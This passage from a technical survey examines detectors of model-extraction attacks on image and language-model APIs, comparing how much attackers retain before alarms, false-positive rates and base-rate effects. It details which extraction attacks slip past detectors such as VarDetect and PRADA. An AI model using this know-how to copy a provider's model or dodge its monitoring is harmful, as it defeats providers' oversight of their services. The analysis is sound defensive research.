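Pal and colleagues' summary gives higher accuracies for the photograph attack at 100,000 queries, 93.96 per cent on signs and 92.57 per cent on house numbers. These match the attack's transfer rates in their full results exactly, so they appear to have been copied from the wrong table. The accuracies above come from the full results.

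To train a sign classifier with 70 per cent accuracy, the Jacobian-based attack needs under 10,000 queries and the photograph attack about 25,000. Random noise falls just short of that accuracy at 100,000. For 80 per cent accuracy, the Jacobian-based attack needs about 20,000 queries and the photograph attack between 30,000 and 100,000. On the clothing task, the Jacobian-based attack had nearly reached its final accuracy at 10,000 queries, and going to 100,000 added less than four points. An alarm after 10,000 queries would therefore come too late to protect the clothing classifier, but it would still prevent an attacker using random noise from copying most of the sign classifier.

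These curves are noisy. Several surrogates got worse when the attacker had more answers, which should not happen on average. One trained on randomly chosen photographs scored 72.9 per cent on clothing after 15,000 queries and 69.7 per cent after 30,000. Dips of that size suggest that retraining alone can change a result by several points. Where a curve is flat, a budget read from the point where it first crosses a threshold could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

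The ranking of attacks also changes from task to task. In Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' tests, the Jacobian-based attack did better than the attack using photographs on clothing and signs, worse on house numbers, and about half as well on CIFAR-10. A provider therefore cannot assume that the strongest attack on one classifier is also the strongest on another.

An attacker who starts from a network already trained on other images can do even better. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (*Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, 2019) ran the Knockoff attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs against five classifiers. The targets and surrogates started from the same kind of pre-trained network. The traffic-sign surrogate reached 94.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.1 for its target, and the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 88.2, compared with 94.6. The weakest result was on retina scans graded for diabetic eye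 disease, where the surrogate scored 53.5 per cent and the target 71.1. The attack was less effective when the API returned only labels, when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, and when the queries were less varied.

### What the attacker could train without the target

A surrogate's accuracy of 80 per cent can overstate the loss, because some of that accuracy may not come from the target. Let Q₀ be the quality of the best model the attacker could train with the same effort but no access to the API. The target's contribution is then Q(n) − Q₀, but most evaluations of extraction report only the surrogate's quality, Q(n).

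Shafran and colleagues estimated this contribution with a simple attacker who holds a random part of the target's training data and uses nothing else. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's surrogate reached 79.2 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent of the data (5,000 images) and 92.1 with half, against the target's 95.5. Results were similar on MNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The surrogate reached 77.9 per cent with a tenth of the data and 81.9 with half, against the target's 83.6.

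They then trained the same surrogates on three kinds of label: the target's full probabilities, its labels alone, and the true labels from the dataset. The surrogates learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy in all three cases. For an attacker who has suitable images, the target only supplied labels, which a person could have supplied instead.

Whether the attack is worthwhile then becomes a matter of price. If the provider labelled n examples at a price p each and paid c each to collect them, and the attacker's figures are nₐ, pₐ and cₐ, the attacker saves money only if

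nₐ(pₐ + cₐ) < n(p + c).

Shafran and colleagues put the cost of labelling CIFAR-10's 60,000 images at $2,000 to $2,400 and treated collection as free. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images breaks even at 80 cents per query. An attacker with no images can use a generative network to create queries on which the surrogate and the target disagree, but this takes about 20 million queries, so the break-even price falls to 0.012 cents. At a tenth of a cent per query, the first attacker would pay $3 and the second $20,000. These figures exclude computing costs, which would make the second attack even less worthwhile.

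Photographs borrowed from other sources help an attacker most when it has little of the training data. With 1 per cent of that data, adding borrowed queries improved the CIFAR-10 surrogate by up to 50 per cent. With half the data, the improvement was at most 1.4 per cent. To find out why borrowed queries help, Shafran and colleagues built a version of the target that gave consistent but invented answers whenever its confidence in a query was low. Extra queries then did little for the attacker, and sometimes left the surrogate worse than one trained on the suitable images alone. The invented answers weakened some of the text attacks less, because their queries resembled the real task. Borrowed queries are therefore useful to the extent that the target's answers to them reveal how it treats ordinary inputs.

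There are good objections to treating the target as just a labelling service. Photographs of cats and lorries are cheap to label, but medical images are not, as Shafran and colleagues accept. Their test also measures only accuracy. An attacker doing reconnaissance needs to learn the target's mistakes, which true labels leave out.

Atli and colleagues found that the attack can improve when the attacker has images from the same distribution as the target's training data, and that no existing detection method, including their own, applies in that case. Such queries look like a customer's. When a task is cheap to label, this attacker gains little from the target beyond the labels, so the provider may lose little if the detector misses the attack. The miss matters more when labelling is expensive, because the labels are then most of what the provider has to protect.

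### Capability at alarm

Capability at alarm combines the detection delay with the quality curve. If the first alarm comes after T queries and the attacker can afford N in all, it is

C = Q(the smaller of T and N).

The definition assumes the provider cuts the attacker off at once. If a security team takes a day to investigate while the account stays open, the answers given during that day count too.

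An alarm after about 100 queries can stop one attacker almost completely and still leave another with most of a copy. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained surrogates on the 100 answers that a Knockoff attacker receives before HODA's alarm. Over ten simulated attackers, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.1 per cent when the queries were CIFAR-100 photographs and 17.8 per cent when they came from TinyImageNet, compared with 79.9 and 78.9 per cent with 50,000 queries. Guessing would give 10 per cent. On CIFAR-100 the surrogates reached only 2.7 and 3.8 per cent. Yet Juuti and colleagues' attacker reached 82.9 per cent agreement with the target model from 100 answers about handwritten digits.

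A detector can take longer to catch an attack and still leave the attacker with a less useful copy. PRADA needed 5,560 queries to catch the line-search attack on the digit classifier, roughly forty times as many as for T-RND. But even after 102,400 queries, the line-search attacker's surrogate agreed with the target on only 6.3 per cent of natural digits, which is worse than guessing. Line search is therefore PRADA's best result on digits when judged by capability at alarm, although its delay is by far the longest.

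Capability at alarm can also be measured for missed attacks, as whatever the full budget allows. When PRADA missed T-RND on traffic signs, the attacker reached 47.6 per cent agreement and 84.8 per cent targeted transfer. At the stricter threshold of 0.94, PRADA raised the alarm just after the seed queries. Juuti and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's capability at detection from their seeds-only results, which are 32.0 per cent agreement and 16.9 per cent transfer. By that estimate, the stricter threshold would cut agreement by a third and transfer by four fifths. The provider can weigh that reduction against the extra false alarms, which it could not do from the detection delay alone.

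In these experiments, however, the attacker already had much of the capability measured at the alarm before sending any queries. The seeds contain the same number of images from every class, so the attacker must already know roughly what each image shows. Anyone can label 100 handwritten digits in a few minutes, so most of the 82.9 per cent agreement on digits is part of Q₀, and no detector could have prevented it. A fair test would report the surrogate's quality both before the first query and at the alarm.

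HODA's figure of 17 per cent may instead be too low. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained the surrogates in the same way as the target, using only 100 borrowed photographs. An attacker who began with a pre-trained network, or who also learned from unlabelled pictures, would probably build a better surrogate from the same answers. The reliability of any figure for capability at alarm therefore depends on how hard the tester tried to make the surrogate good.

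### What attackers kept after VarDetect blocked them

Pal and colleagues tested the defence more directly. They had VarDetect block each attacker when the score crossed the threshold, trained a surrogate on the answers the attacker had received by then, and compared it with one trained on 100,000 queries with no defence. The paper gives the threshold as 0.25 where it describes the experiment but as 0.5 where it introduces the full results, so it is unclear which one produced these figures, which are all percentages.

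| Target | Attack | Accuracy, 100,000 queries | Accuracy, blocked | Transfer, 100,000 queries | Transfer, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Random noise | 25.3 | 7.6 | 60.7 | 42.4 |
| Clothing | Jacobian-based | 84.7 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 63.1 |
| Clothing | Photographs | 80.8 | 12.2 | 81.1 | 55.8 |
| Signs | Random noise | 69.1 | 5.2 | 84.5 | 13.6 |
| Signs | Jacobian-based | 90.4 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 68.5 |
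| Signs | Photographs | 84.5 | 6.7 | 94.0 | 37.9 |
| House numbers | Random noise | 50.7 | 14.6 | 82.5 | 31.5 |
| House numbers | Jacobian-based | 71.1 | 41.4 | 82.3 | 53.5 |
| House numbers | Photographs | 82.5 | 15.7 | 92.6 | 26.9 |

VarDetect left the photograph attacker with a clothing classifier barely better than chance. The Jacobian-based attacker lost only nine percentage points and kept a clothing classifier with 75.5 per cent accuracy. Pal and colleagues take the lower accuracies after blocking as evidence that VarDetect foiled the attacks, which is fair for the photograph attack but not for the Jacobian-based attack on clothing.

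The likely reason is again that the attack begins with natural images. Pal and colleagues ran five attacks that start from natural images of the right kind and then alter them in different ways. After blocking, the surrogates from all five kept between 74.4 and 76.7 per cent accuracy on clothing. Such similar results suggest that the surrogates had learned mainly from the starting images, which the attacks had in common. The photograph attacker sends unsuitable images from the first query, so VarDetect can react before the surrogate has learned much.

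A detector's score is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives. In a separate test on signs and house numbers, VarDetect separated photographs from benign queries less clearly than it separated Jacobian-based images. At a threshold of 1.0, it still raised an alarm for the Jacobian-based attack but no longer for the photographs. Yet when VarDetect blocked both attacks, the attacker using photographs lost far more accuracy. A table of detection rates would count both as successes and omit this difference.

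Averaging over attacks would also hide it. The mean accuracy after blocking in the three clothing rows is 32 per cent, but an attacker who knows these results would choose the attack that leaves 75.5 per cent. The figure that matters to the provider is therefore the highest capability at alarm among the attacks tested.

In several cases, blocking reduced transfer much less than accuracy, so VarDetect protects a provider much less against adversarial examples than against theft. The blocked photograph surrogate classified 12.2 per cent of clothing correctly, but 55.8 per cent of the adversarial examples made with it still fooled the target. In one case outside the table, blocking appeared to help the attacker. An attack that alters house-number images in several small steps had a transfer rate of 39.8 per cent after 100,000 queries and 50.0 per cent when the querying was cut off.

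These transfer rates need to be compared with the effect of random changes, because a large enough change to an image can fool a classifier even if it is random. Juuti and colleagues found that, on digits, random changes misled the target 7.5 per cent of the time, while adversarial changes of the same maximum size, made with the surrogate from the Jacobian-based attack, misled it up to 57.4 per cent of the time. Without a figure for random changes on the clothing classifier, one can't tell how much of the 55.8 per cent comes from what the surrogate learned.

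### Students that lack a skill and students that have it

For language models, Khilar measured capability at alarm on simulated extraction campaigns. For each campaign, Khilar fine-tuned a small student on the prompt-answer pairs the campaign would collect, then tested the student on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems. The plain, undisguised campaign drew its prompts from MetaMathQA, a dataset of generated math problems.

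The shape of the curve depended on the student's starting ability. SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model, solved 3.5 per cent of the test problems before training. It had gained 7.5 percentage points after 1,000 queries, 10.4 after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. The first thousand queries added the most. Each further thousand added about 1.5 points up to 3,000 queries and about 0.8 points from there to 10,000, with no sign that the student had stopped improving.

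Qwen2.5-0.5B, a slightly larger model, could already solve about a third of the problems. It gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, 7.5 from 300 and 8.6 from 900, so the extra queries brought no clear benefit. Similarly, a still larger student tested on harder problems gained 12.0 points from 1,000 queries and 11.6 from 4,000. Khilar's explanation is that these students already had the skill and needed the examples only to learn the expected answer format. Khilar calls this "elicitation" and uses "extraction" only when the student acquires something it lacked.

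Khilar's weekly test typically caught the campaign in the first week, when the weaker student had gained 8.8 points, or 55 per cent of its gain from 10,000 queries. Under the stricter lifetime limit on false alarms, the alarm typically came in the third week, when the student had gained 12.7 points, or 80 per cent. Waiting for stronger evidence tripled the number of queries but raised the student's gain by less than half, because later queries added less.

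Neither rule would have helped against the student that already had the skill. At 1,640 queries a week, the campaign sends its first 100 in about ten hours. The student gains nothing from later queries, so a detector that tests weekly cannot raise an alarm in time. Even a much faster detector would have to act within those 100 queries, which amount to two from each of fifty accounts.

The figures of 8.8 and 12.7 points are estimates from the gain curve, not results from students trained on exactly one or three weeks of answers. Linear interpolation between the measured points, with queries on a logarithmic scale, reproduces both. The curve is based on one small student, one benchmark and two training runs with different random seeds. The runs agreed to within about a point, but both used the same 400 test problems. For a student that solves about 14 per cent of them, the choice of problems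 alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 3.9-point difference between the two rules is about 16 problems.

Khilar also took the answers from the dataset instead of querying a live model. An attacker could have downloaded the same pairs and trained the same student without sending the provider anything, so for this task Q₀ is as high as Q(n). The experiment shows how fast a weak student learns from answers of this kind. A provider's loss would depend on how much better its model's answers are than those already available for free. Measuring that would require a live target and a skill that can't be learned from public datasets.

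## False-positive rates: the unit and the arithmetic

Published false-positive rates are hard to compare because they use different units. For PRADA, Juuti and colleagues report a rate of 0.6 per cent of 50-query chunks at one traffic-sign threshold. For HODA, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report 0.02 per cent of users who each sent 100 queries, and for their MMD test, Liu and colleagues report 0.3 per cent of 1,500-query windows. HODA's figure is fifteen times lower than the MMD test's and thirty times lower than PRADA's, but because the units differ, those ratios do not show how much better HODA is.

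To compare the rates, one has to convert them to the same unit. Suppose a benign client sends enough queries for k tests, and each test has a chance f of raising a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that the client sets off at least one alarm is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^k,

which is close to k × f as long as that product is small. The table applies the formula to a client who sends 6,000 queries, as each of Juuti and colleagues' simulated clients did.

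| Detector | Reported rate | Queries per test | Tests in 6,000 queries | Clients flagged at least once, if tests are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, traffic signs, threshold 0.90 | 0.6% | 50 | 120 | 51% |
| VarDetect, CIFAR-10 | 0.15% | 100 | 60 | 8.6% |
| HODA-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.02% | 100 | 60 | 1.2% |
| MMD test, text | 0.3% | 1,500 | 4 | 1.2% |
| PRADA adapted to text | 7.3% | 1,500 | 4 | 26% |
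| SEAT adapted to text | 13.6% | 1,500 | 4 | 44% |

The conversion removes HODA's fifteenfold advantage over the MMD test, because fifteen HODA tests fit into one 1,500-query window. It assumes that the provider restarts HODA's count every 100 queries, whereas the published version tests each account once. It may also understate VarDetect's false alarms, because VarDetect was designed to recompute its score as queries arrive and so would run far more than 60 tests.

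Khilar counts false alarms per weekly window of traffic from many accounts. At a rate of 1.8 per cent, a provider that scored all its traffic as one window a week would get about one false alarm a year, while a provider that tested each of 100,000 accounts separately would flag 1,800 innocent customers every week. An alarm on pooled traffic can also implicate several accounts at once. Khilar estimates that one of the detectors would flag about 160 benign accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

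### PRADA's 120 chunks

Juuti and colleagues simulated 15 benign clients for each of their two classifiers, five for each of three sources of images. They divided each client's 6,000 queries into 120 chunks and counted a chunk as a false positive if PRADA raised any alarm in it. For the sign classifier, they added five runs of the simulated car.

The table's figure of 51 per cent is unreliable because the chunks are far from independent. PRADA tests the client's whole list of distances after every query, rather than starting afresh with each chunk. By the hundredth chunk, 50 new queries make up only about 1 per cent of the list, so a score that has crossed the threshold may stay past it for many chunks. A single unlucky client can therefore produce a long run of flagged chunks.

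The false-positive rate per chunk limits the share of clients with at least one flagged chunk, even if a client's alarms are dependent. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, a client with 120 chunks has 120 × 0.006 = 0.72 flagged chunks on average. The share of clients flagged is largest, at 72 per cent, if no client has more than one flagged chunk. It is smallest if all the flags fall on a few clients, in every chunk that can raise an alarm. PRADA needs more than 100 distances to raise an alarm, which excludes the first two chunks, so a client can have at most 118 flagged chunks and the lower bound is 0.72/118, or 0.6 per cent.

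The small number of clients narrows this range. The 20 runs on the sign classifier contain about 2,400 chunks, so 0.6 per cent is about 15 flagged chunks. According to Juuti and colleagues, clients who sent Belgian signs or random images raised no false alarms even at high thresholds. The flagged chunks therefore probably came from the other ten runs, so PRADA flagged between one and ten of the 20 simulated clients, or 5 to 50 per cent.

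The false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent at the threshold of 0.94 can be converted more precisely into a rate per client. It excludes the simulated car, so it covers 15 clients and 1,800 chunks, and only one or two flagged chunks would round to 0.1 per cent. PRADA therefore flagged one or two of the 15 clients, or 7 to 13 per cent. If the provider closed an account at its first alarm, that share of clients would wrongly lose their accounts.

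### False alarms add up

Even a well-calibrated test will raise more false alarms the longer the provider keeps running it. A weekly test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has a 15 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 16 independent weeks. In Khilar's later data, a quarter of attack-free 16-week runs had at least one. The detectors' actual weekly rates of 1.8 to 1.9 per cent roughly account for the excess, since they predict 25 or 26 per cent. This agreement is only rough evidence, because there were just 17 later weeks and the runs must have shared most of them. When thresholds were set once on early traffic, they raised alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks, which by the same calculation gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks.

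A provider could instead limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period. The simplest way is to divide the permitted 1 per cent among the 16 weeks, leaving about 0.06 per cent for each. But if each past week gives one score, estimating that threshold directly from past traffic requires about 1,600 weeks of data, or 31 years.

Khilar uses a conformal test martingale, which has no fixed end date. Each week, the provider ranks the new score among n scores from past benign windows. If r of them are at least as high, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1). The provider converts this into a measure of evidence,

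e(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / [p (ln p)²],

and multiplies the weekly values together. In attack-free weeks e(p) averages at most 1, so, as in Wald's test, the product has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. The provider raises an alarm when it does.

This method delays detection. A week with a middling score has a p-value of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.64, cancelling some of the earlier evidence. With 320 past windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, which multiplies the product by 9.4. Two such weeks give 89, just short of 100, so even the most blatant campaign cannot trigger an alarm before the third week, however many queries it sends per week. About 30 more past windows would allow an alarm after two weeks.

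The 1 per cent guarantee also requires new benign windows to be interchangeable with past ones. In one experiment, Khilar scored 960 windows from 24 weeks, or 40 a week. At that rate, 320 windows cover only eight weeks. If people use the service differently in the ninth, the p-values will be too small.

### When most alarms are false

A low false-positive rate can still leave most alarms false, because almost everyone a provider monitors is innocent. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to systems that monitor computers for break-ins. Let π be the share of monitored units that are attacks, d the share of attacks detected and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are true, called precision, is

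precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Axelsson imagined a site that generates a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, only about two thirds of alarms are true at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 events, and about 2 per cent at 1 in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less, since catching 70 per cent of intrusions instead of all of them lowers the share of true alarms only from 66 to 58 per cent at the lower false-positive rate.

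Now suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which are extracting its model, and the detector catches all 100.

| False-positive rate per account | Innocent accounts flagged | Extracting accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are extracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 1.2% (0.02% per test, 60 independent tests) | about 11,900 | 100 | 0.8% |

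At 0.02 per cent, a security team could plausibly inspect all 300 flagged accounts. At 1 per cent, it would have 10,099 to inspect, which would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. The last row uses HODA's published rate but tests each account 60 times, which cancels the benefit of the low rate. For half the flagged accounts to be extracting the model, the false-positive rate per account over the whole monitoring period would have to be 0.01 per cent.

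Precision also depends on whether alarms or accounts are counted. Suppose a detector tests each of one million innocent accounts once, with a false-positive rate of 0.02 per cent, while each of 100 attackers sends 50,000 queries and sets off an alarm every 100 queries. The provider receives 50,000 true alarms and 200 false ones. More than 99 per cent of the alarms are true, but two thirds of the flagged accounts are innocent.

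Liu and colleagues summarise each detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and the share of benign windows it passes. This gives benign and attack traffic equal weight. The MMD test scores 95.1 per cent and the adapted SEAT 82.0. If one window in a thousand contained an attack, the average rates in their tests would give a precision of 23 per cent for the MMD test and 0.6 per cent for SEAT, a much larger relative difference.

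Khilar's results show a similar fall in precision when attackers are rarer. In small windows where the attacker ran at least 14 per cent of the accounts, 94 per cent of the accounts in the groups flagged by one detector belonged to the attacker. In larger populations, where the attacker's share was 1 per cent or less, this fell to 73 per cent in one test and 54 per cent in another. These figures come from traffic into which Khilar had inserted a campaign. Counting false alarms from weeks without a campaign would lower precision further.

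### How much benign traffic a low rate needs

A detector's false-positive rate can be above zero even if an evaluation records no false alarms. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the f at which this chance is 5 per cent, or roughly 3/n.

In Khilar's development data, the detector that later proved most robust raised no alarms in 960 benign windows. If the windows were independent, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 0.3 per cent per window. But windows from the same week share users and topics, so Khilar counts the 24 weeks instead, which gives a bound of about 12 per cent per week. In the later data, the same detector flagged 1.9 per cent of benign windows, six times the bound calculated from windows, and Khilar's main detectors each had false alarms in two or three of the 17 weeks.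 Supporting a claim of at most 1 per cent per week would take 299 independent weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years.

PRADA raised no false alarms on handwritten digits, but this is similarly modest evidence. Counted as 15 clients, the result puts an upper bound of 18 per cent on the share of clients flagged over 6,000 queries. The apparent bound of 0.17 per cent comes from counting the same data as 1,800 chunks.

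HODA's evaluation appears much larger because it simulates 10,000 benign users, but Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew all the users' queries from one pool of some 6,000 images, 60 per cent of the target's test collection. At 100 queries per user, the average image appears about 167 times. The experiment measures fairly precisely how often a random sample from this pool would raise an alarm, but it provides little evidence of how much the rate would vary between clients with different images. The pool could supply only 60 users with no images in common, and zero alarms from 60 independent clients would give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the rate.

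The calibration suggests that the choice of pool affects the false-positive rate. The 40,000 sequences used to set HODA's threshold came from the other 40 per cent of the test collection. If the two pools were interchangeable, a new sequence would score higher than all 40,000 about 0.0025 per cent of the time, or once in 40,000 tries. HODA's false-positive rates were 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. VarDetect's, with its threshold set in the same way, were 0.09 to 0.15 per cent, which is 36 to 60 times the expected rate. The rates were probably higher than expected because the threshold allows for chance variation within one pool but not for differences between pools. These pools were random parts of a single collection, and separate customers would presumably differ more.

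Even if the 10,000 users were independent, two false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06 per cent. To support HODA's 0.02 per cent at this level of confidence, an evaluator would need about 15,000 independent clients and no false alarms.

### What false alarms cost

In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. Based on research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants, Axelsson expected that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

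Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later tested this on 52 volunteers at a university. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and either escalated or dismissed each one. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other. Layman and Roden call these percentages false-alarm rates, but each is a share of alarms, not of benign events. In the example of a million accounts, 67 per cent of alarms are false at a false-positive rate of 0.02 per cent, and 99 per cent are false at a rate of 1 per cent.

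The group with more false alarms took 40 per cent longer over the same number of decisions. It escalated about as many of the true alarms, but the median share of escalations that were correct was only 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the other group. Most of that gap comes from the difference in base rates. The other group escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. Someone who did the same with 43 false alarms and seven true ones would escalate about nine false and six true, so 40 per cent of the escalations would be correct. Both groups made the right decision about three quarters of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of lost time than of worse judgement. Layman and Roden mention an earlier study of phishing emails in which people missed more attacks, but only when 99 per cent of the messages were harmless. A provider with a 1 per cent false-positive rate per account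 would be in that position.

Real alarms may be harder to judge than these, which came with a guide to the relevant evidence. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied analysts' views of security alarms and concluded that making alarms easier to interpret would reduce burnout. Alarms from extraction detectors are hard to interpret because an unusual histogram or a high MMD score gives an analyst little to check. A customer benchmarking the model may also send traffic that really is unusual, so the analyst has to work out its purpose as well as confirm that the score is correct.

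Customers suffer when a provider acts on a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of policy violation, not only extraction. The overturned bans amount to 11 per cent of appeals and 0.4 per cent of bans. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, which is the share of monitored innocent accounts that were banned. The figures do not show how many innocent accounts Anthropic monitored, or how many innocent customers were banned and never appealed.

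## Benign streams: who counts as an ordinary client

A false-positive rate applies only to the kind of client used to measure it. Providers keep their customers' queries private, so outside evaluators need a substitute. The simplest is a random sample of inputs from the target's test set. Some evaluators draw from a related dataset, or send sequences in which each input resembles the one before. Others use public logs of real conversations, which come closest to production logs. Detectors have tended to raise more false alarms on more realistic streams.

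### Test sets and related datasets

HODA's 10,000 benign users, who sent random images from the target's own test set, are the least realistic kind of ordinary client. HODA, PRADA and VarDetect all flagged very few of these users, although they differed greatly in how many attackers they caught. The false alarm rates were probably low because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues calibrated all three detectors on similar random draws.

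Random draws from a related dataset can be an easier test than draws from the training dataset. Juuti and colleagues simulated clients of the traffic-sign classifier using the German signs it was trained on and, separately, Belgian signs. The Belgian signs caused no false alarms even at high thresholds, but the German ones did. One likely reason is that the German dataset contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, so a random draw of 6,000 images can include many near-copies.

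Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on a benign user who sends images from classes the classifier was not trained on, such as a driver who encounters an unfamiliar road sign. They trained the classifier and VarDetect on half the classes of each dataset and had the user send images from the other half. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect flagged this user on the clothing and road sign datasets but not on the house number dataset. At 0.5, it did not flag the user on any of the three datasets and still detected all three kinds of attack.

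The threshold in the experiment where VarDetect blocked attackers was probably 0.25, which both the main text and the appendix text give; only the captions of the appendix tables give 0.5. If so, VarDetect blocked those attackers at a threshold where it had also flagged customers who sent images from unseen classes, on two of three datasets. The blocking experiment could not show these false alarms because its only benign users sent images from familiar classes. The comparison isn't exact, since VarDetect had learned all the classes by the time of the blocking experiment and its scores may have shifted.

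Pal and colleagues describe a customer whose images belong to classes the classifier was not trained on. This customer closely resembles Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' Knockoff attacker, who sends CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. HODA flags nearly all such attackers and would probably flag an honest customer who sent the same pictures, because it relies on how hard images are for the classifier, which depends on what the classifier has learned. For example, most CIFAR-10 test images are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier but hard for a CIFAR-100 one.

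Detectors can also miss attackers who send familiar images. Yao and colleagues found that FDINET detected two attacks on CIFAR-10 less well than on other targets because the attackers' images came from CINIC-10, which partly overlaps with CIFAR-10. Both HODA and FDINET respond to unfamiliar inputs, which are evidence of extraction only if honest customers rarely send them.

### Thirty photographs of one sign

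A camera in a moving car sends many pictures of each sign as the car approaches it. To simulate this, Juuti and colleagues used 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each sequence showing one sign from decreasing distances. They sent the sequences to the classifier in five random orders.

Within a sequence, up to 29 of the 30 distances that PRADA records are small, and a larger one appears when the car reaches a new sign. This mixture departs from the bell curve, as an attacker's distances do, which is why the car triggers many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94. That is the only reported threshold at which PRADA caught every attack on the sign classifier. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment.

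Sequences also cause trouble for detectors that don't use distances. Suppose queries arrive in runs of m, and some feature of a query, such as its hardness, has a correlation ρ with the same feature of any other query in its run. An average over n queries then varies as much as an average over only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent queries. With runs of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, a window of 100 queries is worth about six independent ones. HODA's threshold allows for the chance variation in 100 independent images, so it would be much too strict for such a client. A few blurred signs in a row could fill most of the window with hard images. SEAT looks for similar pairs, and 30 pictures of one sign contain 435 of them.

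### Image detectors on text

Liu and colleagues tested whether detectors designed for images still work on text. They first ran each detector as its designers intended, as far as possible, on streams that were either entirely benign or entirely from an attacker. They then adapted the detectors to 1,500-query windows of text and reset the thresholds using benign text. CAP was designed to alter a language model's answers, but they used it only as a detector, based on its measure of how widely the queries range.

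| Detector | Benign flagged, original method | Attacks flagged, original method | Benign flagged, adapted | Attacks flagged, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 51.6 | 49.0 | 7.3 | 77.8 |
| SEAT | 14.3 | 15.0 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
| CAP | 1.9 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 95.4 |
| MMD test | not applicable | not applicable | 0.3 | 100.0 |

In its original form, PRADA flagged benign streams slightly more often than attacks, so its alarms didn't help distinguish the two. SEAT did no better, although its false-positive rate on images had been below 0.05 per cent. PRADA's assumptions may not hold for text, because distances between ordinary sentence embeddings may not follow a bell curve and the text attacks don't move their queries by fixed steps.

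Part of the improvement after adaptation came from letting the detectors raise an alarm when a score was unusual in either direction, since attack queries can be more or less alike than ordinary text. When Liu and colleagues set the adapted SEAT to raise an alarm only for unusually high similarity, it caught 64.3 per cent of pure attack windows and flagged 7.0 per cent of benign ones. Including unusually low similarity raised detection to 100 per cent, but also raised false alarms to 13.0 per cent.

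When attackers sent only 5 per cent of the queries, a test based on Mahalanobis distance caught 70.5 per cent of windows, compared with 59.0 per cent for the MMD test. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of benign traffic, relative to its usual spread. But the Mahalanobis test also flagged 14.2 per cent of benign windows, so much of its apparent advantage may come from a looser threshold. On five of the fourteen pairings, loosening the MMD threshold raised detection from 74.4 to 83.6 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent.

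The benign streams in this comparison were still artificial. Liu and colleagues mostly drew them from datasets for the targets' tasks, such as film reviews, news articles or questions about Wikipedia passages. The only real conversations were medical questions from WildChat, a public log of chats with ChatGPT. Each simulated customer therefore sent one kind of text. In one pairing, both the customer and the attacker sent SQuAD questions, but only the attacker wrapped them in a template, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing the template. Such a detector might also flag a business that wraps its users' questions in its own template.

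### Random splits and successive weeks

Liu and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent with the MMD test and got 0.3 per cent. The rate was far higher on real chat traffic. Khilar ran a version of the test on 24 successive weeks of WildChat, with a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of attack-free windows, and it flagged 11.6 per cent.

The main difference between the two studies is how they divided the benign queries. Liu and colleagues put a random 80 per cent of each dataset in the reference pool and drew the test windows from the rest. A random split gives both parts the same mix of topics, so the traffic cannot drift. Khilar compared each week with the four weeks before it, and people's interests had changed in the meantime. The choice of text encoder probably doesn't explain the gap in false-positive rates, because Liu and colleagues' rate stayed at 0.3 per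 cent when they tried MiniLM, the encoder Khilar used.

Harmless drift, such as a new topic, raises the MMD score as much as an equally distinctive attack with the same share of the traffic, so it would cause false alarms about as often as the test would catch that attack. Larger windows therefore make the test more sensitive to both drift and attacks.

Khilar's first experiments on the log, which used a different score, illustrate both problems. Each had a target false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

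| How Khilar set the threshold | False alarms, 100 accounts | False alarms, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, from early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| From the four preceding weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| From the four preceding weeks, scoring each week against the traffic just before it | 3.4% | 28.7% |

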